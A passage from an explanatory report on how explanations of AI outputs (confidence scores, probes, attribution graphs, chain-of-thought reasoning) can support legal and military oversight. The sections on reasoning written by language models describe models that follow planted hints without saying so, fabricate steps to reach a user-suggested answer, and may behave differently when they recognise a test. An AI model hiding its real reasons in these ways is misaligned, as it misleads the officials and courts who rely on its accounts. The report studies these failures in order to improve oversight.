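A threshold is therefore defensible as a minimum corrected confidence, below which the officer may not rely on the label. If the confidence is higher, the officer still has to verify the truck's use, look for contrary evidence and assess the expected harm. An order to attack everything above 80% would omit these steps.

### Where a confidence report is enough

Confidence reports are most useful to commanders who have to foresee a system's effects. A commander can use the detector's error rates and an estimate of local traffic to predict 49 false flags for every 1,000 vehicles, then decide whether there are enough officers to check them. The assessor should require separate test figures for civilian vehicles and for the highest confidence scores.

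When judging a single truck, the officer can use a corrected score, but not an uncorrected one, to decide how much more evidence to seek. Even with a corrected score, the officer can't tell what to check, because the doubt behind a figure of 28% could come from haze or from a pipe that resembles a gun.

A sudden drop in confidence or a warning about an unfamiliar image is a good alarm for an officer who may need to intervene, because it takes only a second or two to read. Steady high confidence is a poor reason to let an attack continue, especially if the enemy may be using disguises.

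Afterwards, a recorded confidence figure helps investigators establish what the officer knew, provided the log also contains the threshold, the traffic estimate and the names of the people who set them. Investigators can't use the figure to explain why the software mislabelled that truck. A confidence figure would not satisfy the refused loan applicant either, because she can't learn from "high risk, 87%" which of her data the bank used or what she could contest.

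## Mechanistic circuits and probes

An investigator who wants to know why software mislabelled a truck may have to look inside its neural network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's activity, meaning the numbers its layers compute from a particular input, and try to work out which concepts those numbers represent and how they lead to the output. Some of their tools need so little computation that they can run on every picture, while others require hours of expert work to analyze a single sentence.

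### Reading one concept with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that detects one concept in a network's activity. To build a probe for army yards, developers run the network on pictures of trucks in army yards and pictures of trucks elsewhere, and record the activity of one layer. They then choose weights so that a weighted sum separates the two groups:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the layer's numbers, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b is a fixed offset. If the score is above a threshold, the probe reports an army yard. Calculating the score takes very little computation compared with running the network, so a probe can run while the system is in use.

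In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a probe could detect that someone writing to a chatbot wanted help with something harmful. They trained the probe on about 4,000 requests to the model Gemma 2 9B and tested it on 3,850 requests of unfamiliar kinds. Some were harmful requests disguised with new tricks for getting around a model's refusals. Others only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of words in a dangerous text. The probe ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one 99.9% of the time.

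That result depended on a correction to the data. In an early version, only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have learned to treat a question mark as a sign of good intentions. The researchers removed this difference, along with others in formatting. A probe for army yards could similarly learn to detect the camera instead of the yard if all the yard pictures came from one camera.

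Even an accurate probe gives mostly false alarms when what it detects is rare enough. A buyer should therefore ask for the same evidence as for any other detector, including the probe's error rates on hard cases and an estimate of how common what it detects is.

A probe also doesn't show that the network uses the concept. The network may register the army yard and still base its label on the gun barrel. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to be careful about what they infer from the mere presence of information in a network. To learn whether the yard affects the label, researchers have to change the activity that represents the yard and see whether the label changes.

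### Splitting activity into features

Developers can build a probe only for a concept they have thought of and can illustrate with examples. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find concepts that nobody specified in advance. Examining single units rarely identifies these concepts, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units.

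A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a layer's activity (h) as a long list of features (a), most of them zero for any one input, and then rebuilds the activity from that list (ĥ). In a simple version:

a = max(0, W h + b)

ĥ = V a + c

During training, a program adjusts W, V, b and c to make this total as small as possible:

|h − ĥ|² + λ (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ)

The first part is the error in the rebuilt activity. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. People then label each feature, for example as "gun barrel", by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

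Smith and colleagues found that such features generalised worse than an ordinary probe. They had expected the opposite, because a few clear concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. The best single feature could not separate even the training examples properly. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The rebuilt activity also lacked some relevant information, since a probe trained on ĥ did worse than one trained on h.

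Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, likewise found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders on several tasks where the autoencoders had looked promising. But a sparse autoencoder feature led the DeepMind team to the question marks, and Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed the problem with ordinary probes alone. Features can therefore be useful when a reviewer doesn't yet know what might be wrong. Once the reviewer has a suspicion and some labelled examples, a probe is usually the better tool.

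### From Dallas to Austin

A list of active features still doesn't show how they combine to produce an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that traces a path from a prompt to the next word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

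The analysis went through these steps:

1. The researchers trained a substitute for part of the model. It replaced the ordinary units with 30 million features, each of which can contribute to several later layers.
2. They ran the prompt and recorded which features were active. Wherever the substitute's activity differed from the original's, they added an "error node" to make up the difference.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one, by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection.
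4. They removed the features and connections that had little influence on the answer.
5. They labelled the remaining features and grouped similar ones together.

In the resulting attribution graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". The "Dallas" features also promoted "Austin" more directly, so the model used both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

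Because the graph describes the substitute, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers tested it by changing the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku itself:

| Change inside the model | Effect |
|---|---|
| None | The model answers "Austin" |
| Suppress the "Dallas" features | "Texas" activity falls, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | The model gives a word that is not a capital |
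| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last test is the most convincing. Suppressing features might spoil an answer merely by disrupting the network, but disruption alone would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers had put in. The researchers also fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects.

An opposing expert could still object to such tests. "Suppressing" here means pushing features to a negative multiple of their original activity, a stronger change than switching them off. In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that they usually changed several features at once and tried different layers, then used the layer with the largest effect. These choices are reasonable in exploratory research, but in a legal dispute the expert presenting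 the tests should fix them in advance or report the results for every layer.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues found that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even those capture only a small part of what the model does.

When the substitute runs without corrections, its output often differs from the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a small 18-layer research model, where the best substitute predicted the same next word about 50% of the time. They excluded cases the original model got wrong and the easiest cases, where it was more than 80% confident. By a normalised measure of error, the features failed to reproduce about 11.5% of the small model's activity and 21.7% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's.

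The error nodes fill this gap, so the corrected graph for a single prompt always gives exactly the original output. The researchers built in that match, so it is not evidence that the graph is right. A better measure is how much of the influence in the graph passes through features that people can interpret. In one example from the small model, features and input words supplied 80% of what fed into the important nodes, but the researchers could trace only 61% of the influence on the answer back to the input without meeting an error node. Removing nine-tenths of a graph's nodes to make it easier for people to read typically also loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

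Unusual inputs make this worse. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software, the model refused, but almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. Investigators will often face unusual inputs, because systems tend to fail on them.

The graphs also omit attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a language model draws on. They include the information that attention moves, but not why it was moved. In one example, a model was asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, and correctly answered B. The graph showed little more than that the model had marked B as the right answer, and did not show how it had identified 1945. An intelligence analyst who asked a language model to choose between "(A) military" and "(B) civilian"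 could get an equally uninformative explanation.

Finally, the substitute may reach the same result through different steps. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, one kind of substitute showed a chain of seven steps for a prompt about Copenhagen, while another collapsed them into a single layer. When they changed a feature in both the substitute and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for identifying which concepts matter than for showing the exact sequence of steps.

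### Many circuits for one behaviour

Better tools might reduce these errors, but they may not lead to a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that the researchers could list and check the possible explanations. One network learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. A network can compute this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and then that they are not both 1. It could also check for "first but not second", then for "second but not first", and accept either.

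The researchers found 85 circuits that gave every answer correctly with the rest of the network removed. These circuits had an average of 535.8 possible interpretations each as a sequence of logical steps, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network, most of them incompatible. When the researchers repeated the experiment with networks of different sizes, none had exactly one explanation, and larger networks generally had more. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but didn't solve the problem. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

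This is partly because the test was lenient. A circuit passed if it was sufficient to produce the answers, whether or not the full network depended on it. Méloux and colleagues also worked in reverse, starting from a proposed algorithm and testing by intervention whether the network's activity followed it. Fewer explanations passed this stricter test, but less than 2% of the networks had exactly one passing explanation.

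Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks are very different from language models, but two papers from 2026 study language models directly. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a language model can contain several circuits that overlap little but reproduce the same behaviour equally well. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. If the same holds for targeting software, competing explanations will be most common when the software has low confidence about a truck, and those cases are the most likely to end up in court.

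Different circuits do not always mean different reasons. A model may run several circuits in parallel, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a case in Llama-2 7B where multiple circuits wrote the answer at the same time. Some of the disagreement between circuits comes from noisy measurement. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that the circuit identified can change from one sample to the next even if a unique one exists, and that more data could reduce this variation.

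### When a court wants the reason

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how this could affect a legal document. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to describe the system's general logic in their technical documentation. Mahale studied how GPT-2 small, a small language model, performs a standard task in which it must work out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. He ran the circuit analysis with thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and used a fixed rule to convert each circuit into a statement for the documentation.

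Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement. Two of these combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour mainly in the model's early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared 4% or less of their connections. Requiring the same evaluation measure reduced disagreement only to 59.4%.

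A court would have little use for a statement about early or late layers. Mahale also wrote more relevant statements, meant for a person affected by a decision, that began with the part of the input that had mattered most. Even in the simplest version, which allowed only two possible statements, the statements differed in 39.5% of pairs. The study covers one old model and one task, and the circuits did agree more than random ones of the same size, but the result is still a strong reason not to accept a circuit from a single analyst.

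Suppose a manufacturer's expert tells a court that the software labelled a truck military because of its gun barrel, and presents a circuit that reproduces the label. The victims' expert presents another, which starts from the army yard in the background and reproduces the label equally well. The court cannot choose between them on that evidence. But it can order a test that suppresses each concept separately and then both together in the original model, and repeats the comparison with edited pictures:

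| Suppressed | Possible result 1 | Possible result 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Barrel only | Military | Civilian |
| Yard only | Military | Military |
| Both | Civilian | Civilian |

With the first result, either concept was enough to produce the label, so the label would have been the same if the truck had carried no gun. The label then had no single reason, which is just as useful for the court to know. With the second result, the label depended on the barrel, and the yard circuit alone was not enough to produce it.

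Many legal questions are of this narrower kind. To decide whether a manufacturer was negligent, a court may only need to know whether the software relied on backgrounds and whether reasonable testing would have revealed this. Hundreds of different circuits could lead to the same answer. Méloux and colleagues likewise suggest that an explanation need not be unique if its purpose is to predict or control a system's behavior.

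Non-uniqueness is a bigger problem where the law requires an explanation of the procedure itself, as the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment does. A bank with thousands of valid circuits could pick one that includes income and omits district. As with feature attributions, the bank should have to choose its method before it sees the result. A court or regulator should also let the applicant's expert repeat the analysis with other reasonable settings, and rely only on conclusions that both analyses support. Mahale proposes a similar rule that would require at least 80% of defensible analyses to give the same statement. In his main test, 41% of the analyses gave the most common statement.

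### Circuits in 2026

Researchers have since made circuit analysis easier to apply to larger models. *CircuitKIT* (2026) combines tools for finding, evaluating and altering circuits in language models with several billion parameters, and lists safety audits among its uses. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that produces one circuit for a whole task, whereas Anthropic's graphs each cover one prompt. A certifier would usually want a circuit for the whole task, while someone investigating a particular strike would usually want a graph for a single prompt.

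However, a circuit for a whole task can hide differences between cases. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows that standard methods may merge several mechanisms into one reported circuit. For example, software might recognise some trucks by their guns and others by the yards they stand in, and a combined circuit would describe neither group correctly. The paper proposes sorting the examples by how the model processes them, then finding a circuit for each group. A circuit can also change when the analyst swaps in equivalent examples. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that the circuit will stay the same. Such a guarantee makes an analysis repeatable, but a stable circuit can still be only one of several valid ones.

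Another obstacle is labour. According to Anthropic, understanding a circuit for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort in 2025. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates one of the slowest steps by having language models label the features. People must still check the labels, since even experts get them wrong. In a study of how Claude adds numbers, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

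It may also be possible to trace circuits without the substitute. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activity can be described as sparsely with its own neurons as with autoencoder features, and they trace circuits directly through the neurons. This would avoid the mismatch between the substitute and the original. However, the finding conflicts with earlier results from Ameisen and colleagues, whose trained features clearly outperformed neurons, so an assessor should ask for a comparison on the model in question.

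Other developers change the model instead of the method of analysis. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, for example, have most of their weights set to zero, which leaves far fewer connections to trace. This approach is attractive for a new system with a narrow purpose, because the developers can plan for explanation from the start. It is much less useful to an army or bank that has already bought an ordinary model.

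Anthropic now examines the internals of its models as part of its pre-release checks. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a wide-ranging alignment assessment. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, the company used sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic looked for internal signs that the model recognised a test without mentioning it, then suppressed those signs to see whether its behaviour changed.

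This use matters for certification because good test results are weak evidence if a system behaves differently when it recognises a test. A certifier who cannot rule this out from the outputs alone has a reason to ask for internal evidence too.

Less research has been done on systems like the officer's. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies mechanistic methods to models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. It notes that splitting activity into features creates so many nodes that testing them all directly is impractical, so researchers settle for partial maps. For decision support, the closest example is a study of medical diagnosis in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. That study used a general-purpose language model, so a hospital could not rely on it as evidence about a diagnostic product.

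### Optimists and sceptics

Lindsey and colleagues compare their method to a microscope, whose worth depends on what people discover with it. On this view, a tool that works for a quarter of prompts is valuable if it reveals mechanisms that nobody could have inferred from the outputs, and researchers can learn from its failures what to improve. Others have been able to check the method because Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made it available for models with public weights. Neuronpedia reports replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind.

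The sceptics doubt that a network contains a definite set of human concepts. After comparing sparse autoencoders with probes, Smith and colleagues gave basic research on the autoencoders a lower priority. They thought that autoencoders and related techniques, including those that produce the features in Anthropic's graphs, were not useless but were unlikely to transform the field soon. They remained enthusiastic about probes as monitors that need little compute. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of the whole approach. Anthropic has continued to develop sparse autoencoders, and in June 2026 Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) still described them in *Circuits Updates* as valuable.

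The two laboratories disagree partly because they want different things from the tools. DeepMind tested how well they detect a known problem for which it had thousands of labelled examples, and a probe is hard to beat at that task. An auditor looking for unknown problems has no such examples. Legal assessors face both situations, and in either they can apply the sceptics' standard by asking whether a method reveals something a simpler one would have missed.

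### Who can use a circuit

An officer with four minutes to judge whether a truck is a military target cannot use an attribution graph that takes hours to interpret. Faster software would not entirely solve this, because the officer would still have to work out what a diagram of the network's features implied about the truck. Experts who study the system beforehand can turn their findings into a short instruction, such as not to rely on the system's label when a truck is parked in an army yard.

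A probe could then trigger that instruction when it is needed. If it detected a yard, the screen might show "Background may be affecting this label. Check the vehicle itself." This is more helpful than a lower confidence score because an officer can read it in a few seconds and know what to do next. It could also prompt an officer to abort an attack in progress. But as with other monitors, the absence of a warning is only weak evidence that the label is correct, since the probe covers only the faults its developers anticipated. They also have to retest the probe each time they retrain the network.

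Reviewers and certifiers have enough time for circuit analysis and, if the contract provides for it, the necessary access. They can use features to search for unsuspected shortcuts, then confirm each one by intervening in the model and by changing real pictures. A commander who has to foresee the system's errors needs only the confirmed results, and the possibility of other circuits hardly matters for that purpose.

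Investigators can trace a single disputed output if someone has kept the exact input and model version. They also need the model's weights, which a supplier may regard as a trade secret, so a court may have to order access for an independent expert. A circuit would not help the refused loan applicant herself, but the same expert could check for her whether the bank's plain-language explanation matches what the model did. Researchers have begun similar checks on language models. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) compares circuits with a model's written reasoning, because a model can do a sum one way and describe a different method.

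## Reasons written by language models

A language model that drafts an assessment of a truck as probably military can also write a paragraph giving reasons, with almost no extra computation, and an officer can read it without an expert's help. Many engineers already treat such text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that of 1,000 recent papers that used a model's step-by-step reasoning, 244 presented it as a way to interpret the model. The share was 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

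Many current models write out a series of steps before they answer, which researchers call the chain of thought (CoT). The answer often contains a justification too. The officer usually sees only the answer, perhaps with a summary of the steps. Both the steps and the justification can sound sensible without being faithful.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test this by planting a hint:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say C.
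2. They ask again, but add a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
3. If the model now answers A, the hint probably caused the change.
4. They check whether the model's reasons mention the hint and rely on it.

faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasons credit the hint / all answers that the hint changed

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and code that seemed to leak the answer key, to questions from two standard tests of general knowledge and graduate-level science. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so detail is not evidence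 that an account is faithful. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates a little before the improvement stopped.

Suppose an analyst has written "probably a rocket launcher" in the truck's file, and this remark changes the model's assessment from civilian to military. The model's written reasons mention only the truck's outline and the tracks behind it. The officer, who has also read the remark, now believes that the analyst and the model reached the same conclusion independently, when the model's assessment depended on the remark.

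*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation can leave something out without being unfaithful, because nobody should expect a network's computation to translate neatly into a step-by-step story. That is a fair point about the word "unfaithful", but the officer still needs to know about a remark that reversed the assessment.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions, without the planted hints that might be criticized as artificial, though models trained to reason in steps did better. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues well for it both times. For example, an assessor could ask whether convoy A is larger than convoy B and, in a separate session, whether B is larger than A. If the model answers yes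 to both, it probably fitted its arguments to the answer.

### Rates for newer models

Young repeated the hint experiment on 12 models with public weights. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints based on an answer they had supposedly given earlier (35.5%) or on the user's opinion (53.9%).

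The officer sees less than these rates suggest. Words about the hint appeared in the steps about 87.5% of the time but in the answer only about 28.6% of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the model. In 55.4% of them, the steps referred to the hint but the answer omitted it. A buyer should therefore test the text that operators will see.

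*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reran the test on 30 models. It corrects a claim in some of Anthropic's system cards (the reports that developers publish with new models) that recent Claude models rarely or never follow such hints. Every Claude model in the rerun still followed them, though recent ones did so less often than older ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed incorrect hints most often, and they rarely mentioned the hints they followed. The researchers could see only a summary of these models' reasoning steps, which may have left out some mentions, and an official who sees the same summary would also miss any mentions it left out.

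All 30 models were more likely to acknowledge a hint when it was wrong than when it was right. This is mildly reassuring, because the wrong hints are the dangerous ones.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. The rerun did not reproduce the original figures for DeepSeek-R1, and part of the difference seems to come from which AI model judged the transcripts. Measured faithfulness was far lower with Claude 3 Opus as the judge than with Claude Opus 4.8 on the same transcripts. Young also reports that three ways of scoring the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

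For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports a case similar to the analyst's remark. When a health question included the patient's opinion, that opinion shifted the model's answers, but the reasoning steps gave a rationale that looked independent of it. The final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than those of GPT-5.6 Sol did. The reasoning steps therefore do not always reveal more than the final answer about what influenced it, so an assessor has to test both.

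Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call for several faithfulness tests, because a hint test cannot show whether a model depends on the steps it writes. To check this, testers alter or remove some steps and see whether the answer changes. Davies and Bearman audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, so buyers cannot get the full set from these developers.

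### How Claude added 36 and 59

Hint experiments show that a model's reasons leave something out. In one case, Anthropic's researchers also traced the model's active features and compared its reasons with what happened inside it.

Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, which it answered correctly. One path inside the model estimated the sum at about 92. Another worked only on the last digits and had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

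Nothing suggests that the model intended to deceive. It learned to add from one kind of example and to explain addition from another, and training did not require its explanations to match its method. The explanation is a valid proof that the answer is 95, which anyone can check, but it does not describe how the model reached that answer.

In a second, more worrying case, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate directly. The user had suggested that the final answer was 4, and the last step was to multiply by 5. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, a number it had obtained by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written calculation changed to arrive at the new one. An official who suggests a conclusion to a model and then asks for an assessment may likewise get made-up intermediate steps that appear to confirm that conclusion.

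### When the steps have to be written down

Written reasoning is much more informative when the model cannot do the task without it. A language model produces text piece by piece, and for each piece information passes through the layers once, from first to last. In the usual design, later layers' results can reach early layers only through the text the model writes. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore leave some trace in the text.

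For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave models mathematics problems that they had failed ten times out of ten, together with a clue to the answer. Some clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as solving a brainteaser in an email exchange and adding 4. Among 21,272 responses where the model could not have used the clue without written steps, METR found only three that plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

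This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. If the clue was "7 + 8 × 2", a response passed if it multiplied 8 by 2 and added 7, even if it claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream. When METR required responses to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on hard clues. The relaxed definition suits an engineer who wants to notice odd behavior, but is less suitable for a court, where the source of a piece of information is often the point in dispute.

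METR also had another model read the reasoning and decide whether a clue had been used. This model caught 99.3% of the cases where one had, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of genuine solutions. However, METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues consistently. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* also found that longer reasoning is more informative, and that reasoning is far more informative than a model's actions and outputs alone.

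How much the officer can learn from a model's written reasons depends largely on the task. A model that adds up ammunition deliveries from a dozen reports probably needs its written steps to reach the total, and the officer can follow them. A model may need no written steps to decide whether a description sounds military, so any reasons it gives could have played no part in its decision.

Models can also do a growing range of tasks without writing out steps. The British government's AI Security Institute measured the difficulty, expressed in minutes, of competition mathematics problems that a model can solve half the time without writing anything down. OpenAI reports 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. An assessor who relies on METR's finding should repeat the test whenever the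 supplier changes the model.

### Why law accepts reasons from people

In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings and nobody mentioned the position, so all their explanations would count as unfaithful under the hint test.

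Courts accept officials' reasons even though people lack perfect insight into themselves, so it would be inconsistent to reject a model's reasons merely because they may not describe the true cause. Courts accept an official's reasons because, as with a soldier, they can question and punish the person who gives them. They can also hold the official to the same reason in the next case.

A language model can also answer follow-up questions, but its later answers are new text that may not draw on what produced the first one, and the model faces no penalty if they are false. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice, and that its explanations may simply agree with the user.

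Investigators can run a case through a model a thousand times with a single fact changed, which nobody can do with an official. This is a better way to examine the model's decision than asking the model to explain it.

Responsibility has to rest with a person who adopts the reasons. If Herbert, the personnel executive, pastes the model's paragraph into April's rejection letter unread, the letter gives reasons he never held and that may not explain the system's output. If he confirms that April lacks a licence the job requires, and would reject anyone without it, the reason is his own and he can defend it. He still has to check that the model flagged the missing licence for every applicant who lacked one, because a biased system can give a true reason for each rejection while favouring other applicants with the same defect.

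### Claims the officer can check

Written reasons are most useful when the officer treats them as claims about the world. The officer then decides based on the evidence for those claims, so it matters less whether they caused the model's recommendation.

| Sentence in the assessment | What the officer can do with it |
|---|---|
| "The 14:20 image shows a launch tube on the truck bed." | Open the image and look |
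| "The truck left a known launch site at 13:50." | Check the surveillance log |
| "The launch tube weighed more heavily than the civilian number plate." | Nothing, because it describes the model and not the truck |
| "Confidence is 90%." | Nothing, without a record of how often such figures are right |

The assessment should link each claim to its source, since models can invent sources. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. The source must also be independent of the model. If the surveillance log is a summary by the same model, the officer cannot verify a claim by checking it against the log.

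An assessment made up of true claims can still mislead by omission. It may mention the launch tube but leave out a report that the enemy mounts dummy tubes on farm trucks. An army can require a separate list of evidence against the recommendation, but the same model may leave the report out of that list too. For important targets, someone has to search the file without starting from the model's account.

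### Uses and limits in the four tasks

Written reasons are most useful to the officer who has to judge an individual case, if they include claims with sources and four minutes is enough time to open those sources. The officer should ignore the model's statements about its own thinking, and should not count the model's conclusion as a second source if the model had read the analyst's opinion.

A large collection of a model's reasons is worth studying for a commander or reviewer who has to foresee its errors. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that the explanations contain some self-knowledge. At least in a task about predicting income, misleading explanations were also no more common when the changed detail was a person's sex or race than when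 it was something else. But a reviewer should use the reasons to identify possible causes and then test those by changing the input, as with feature attributions.

A paragraph takes too long to read for an officer who may have to abort an attack within 20 seconds, and it describes the situation as it was when the model wrote it. A single line such as "People now beside the truck" could work if shown with the new image, which is what gives the line its value.

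After an attack or a refusal, the saved text is good evidence of what the officer or official read, but weak evidence of why the model produced its output. Investigators should work from the original text, including the full steps if the supplier kept them, because an explanation requested months later would be newly written. Summaries are a poor substitute. In the AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. For the refused loan applicant, a fluent letter from a language model does not meet the *Dun & Bradstreet* standard by itself. The bank would have to rerun the system that refused her, with the stated factors changed, to show that the letter describes what the system did.

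## Testing whether operators can catch the system's errors

An officer given a faithful explanation can still approve the wrong trucks. The explanation supports human control only if people reject wrong outputs more often with it than without it. Assessors can measure this in a trial, but trials so far give little reason to assume that explanations have this effect.

### Why overall accuracy is the wrong measure

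Suppose officers review 200 vehicle labels, 20 of which are wrong. One group sees only the labels, and a comparable group also sees explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 170 of 180 | 178 of 180 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Wrong labels rejected | 8 of 20 (40%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Correct decisions overall | 178 of 200 (89%) | 181 of 200 (90.5%) |

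A decision is correct if the officer accepts a right label or rejects a wrong one. With explanations, the officers accept eight more right labels but reject five fewer wrong ones, so they make three more correct decisions. The supplier could truthfully advertise an improvement, although the officers now accept 17 of the 20 wrong labels.

Overall accuracy hides this because right labels outnumber wrong ones by nine to one. An officer who approved everything without looking would score 90%, which is better than the group that caught 40% of the mistakes. The rejection rate alone can mislead too, since an officer who refused every label would catch every error. A simple measure that avoids both problems is:

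discrimination = share of right outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted

This difference is 34.4 percentage points without explanations (94.4% − 60%) and 13.9 points with them (98.9% − 85%). It would be about zero for an operator who approved everything, refused everything or tossed a coin.

The two kinds of mistake also differ in severity. The explanations prevent eight wrongful refusals and cause five wrongful approvals, so they do more harm than good if a wrongful approval is more than 1.6 times (8/5) as bad as a wrongful refusal. A wrongful approval would easily exceed that threshold if it could kill the truck's passengers, while a refusal only meant that someone took a second look at the truck.

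### Designing the trial

A trial that could support a legal judgement would go as follows:

1. Recruit people who do the job and give them the training that ordinary users will get.
2. Assign them at random to work without the system, with its output alone, or with its output and the explanation.
3. Use past cases with known answers, including errors the system really makes, and don't tell the operators which outputs are wrong or how many.
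4. Reproduce the workload, interruptions and time limits of the real task.
5. Record each decision, the reason for it and how long it took.
6. Compare how many wrong outputs the groups reject, then how many right ones they refuse.

Testers should keep the explanations the system actually produced for its errors. They can also test whether people will believe any explanation, even a faulty one. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the factors in some explanations and showed them to doctors without saying that they were faulty. If faulty explanations work as well as the real ones, the real ones are probably just reassuring people.

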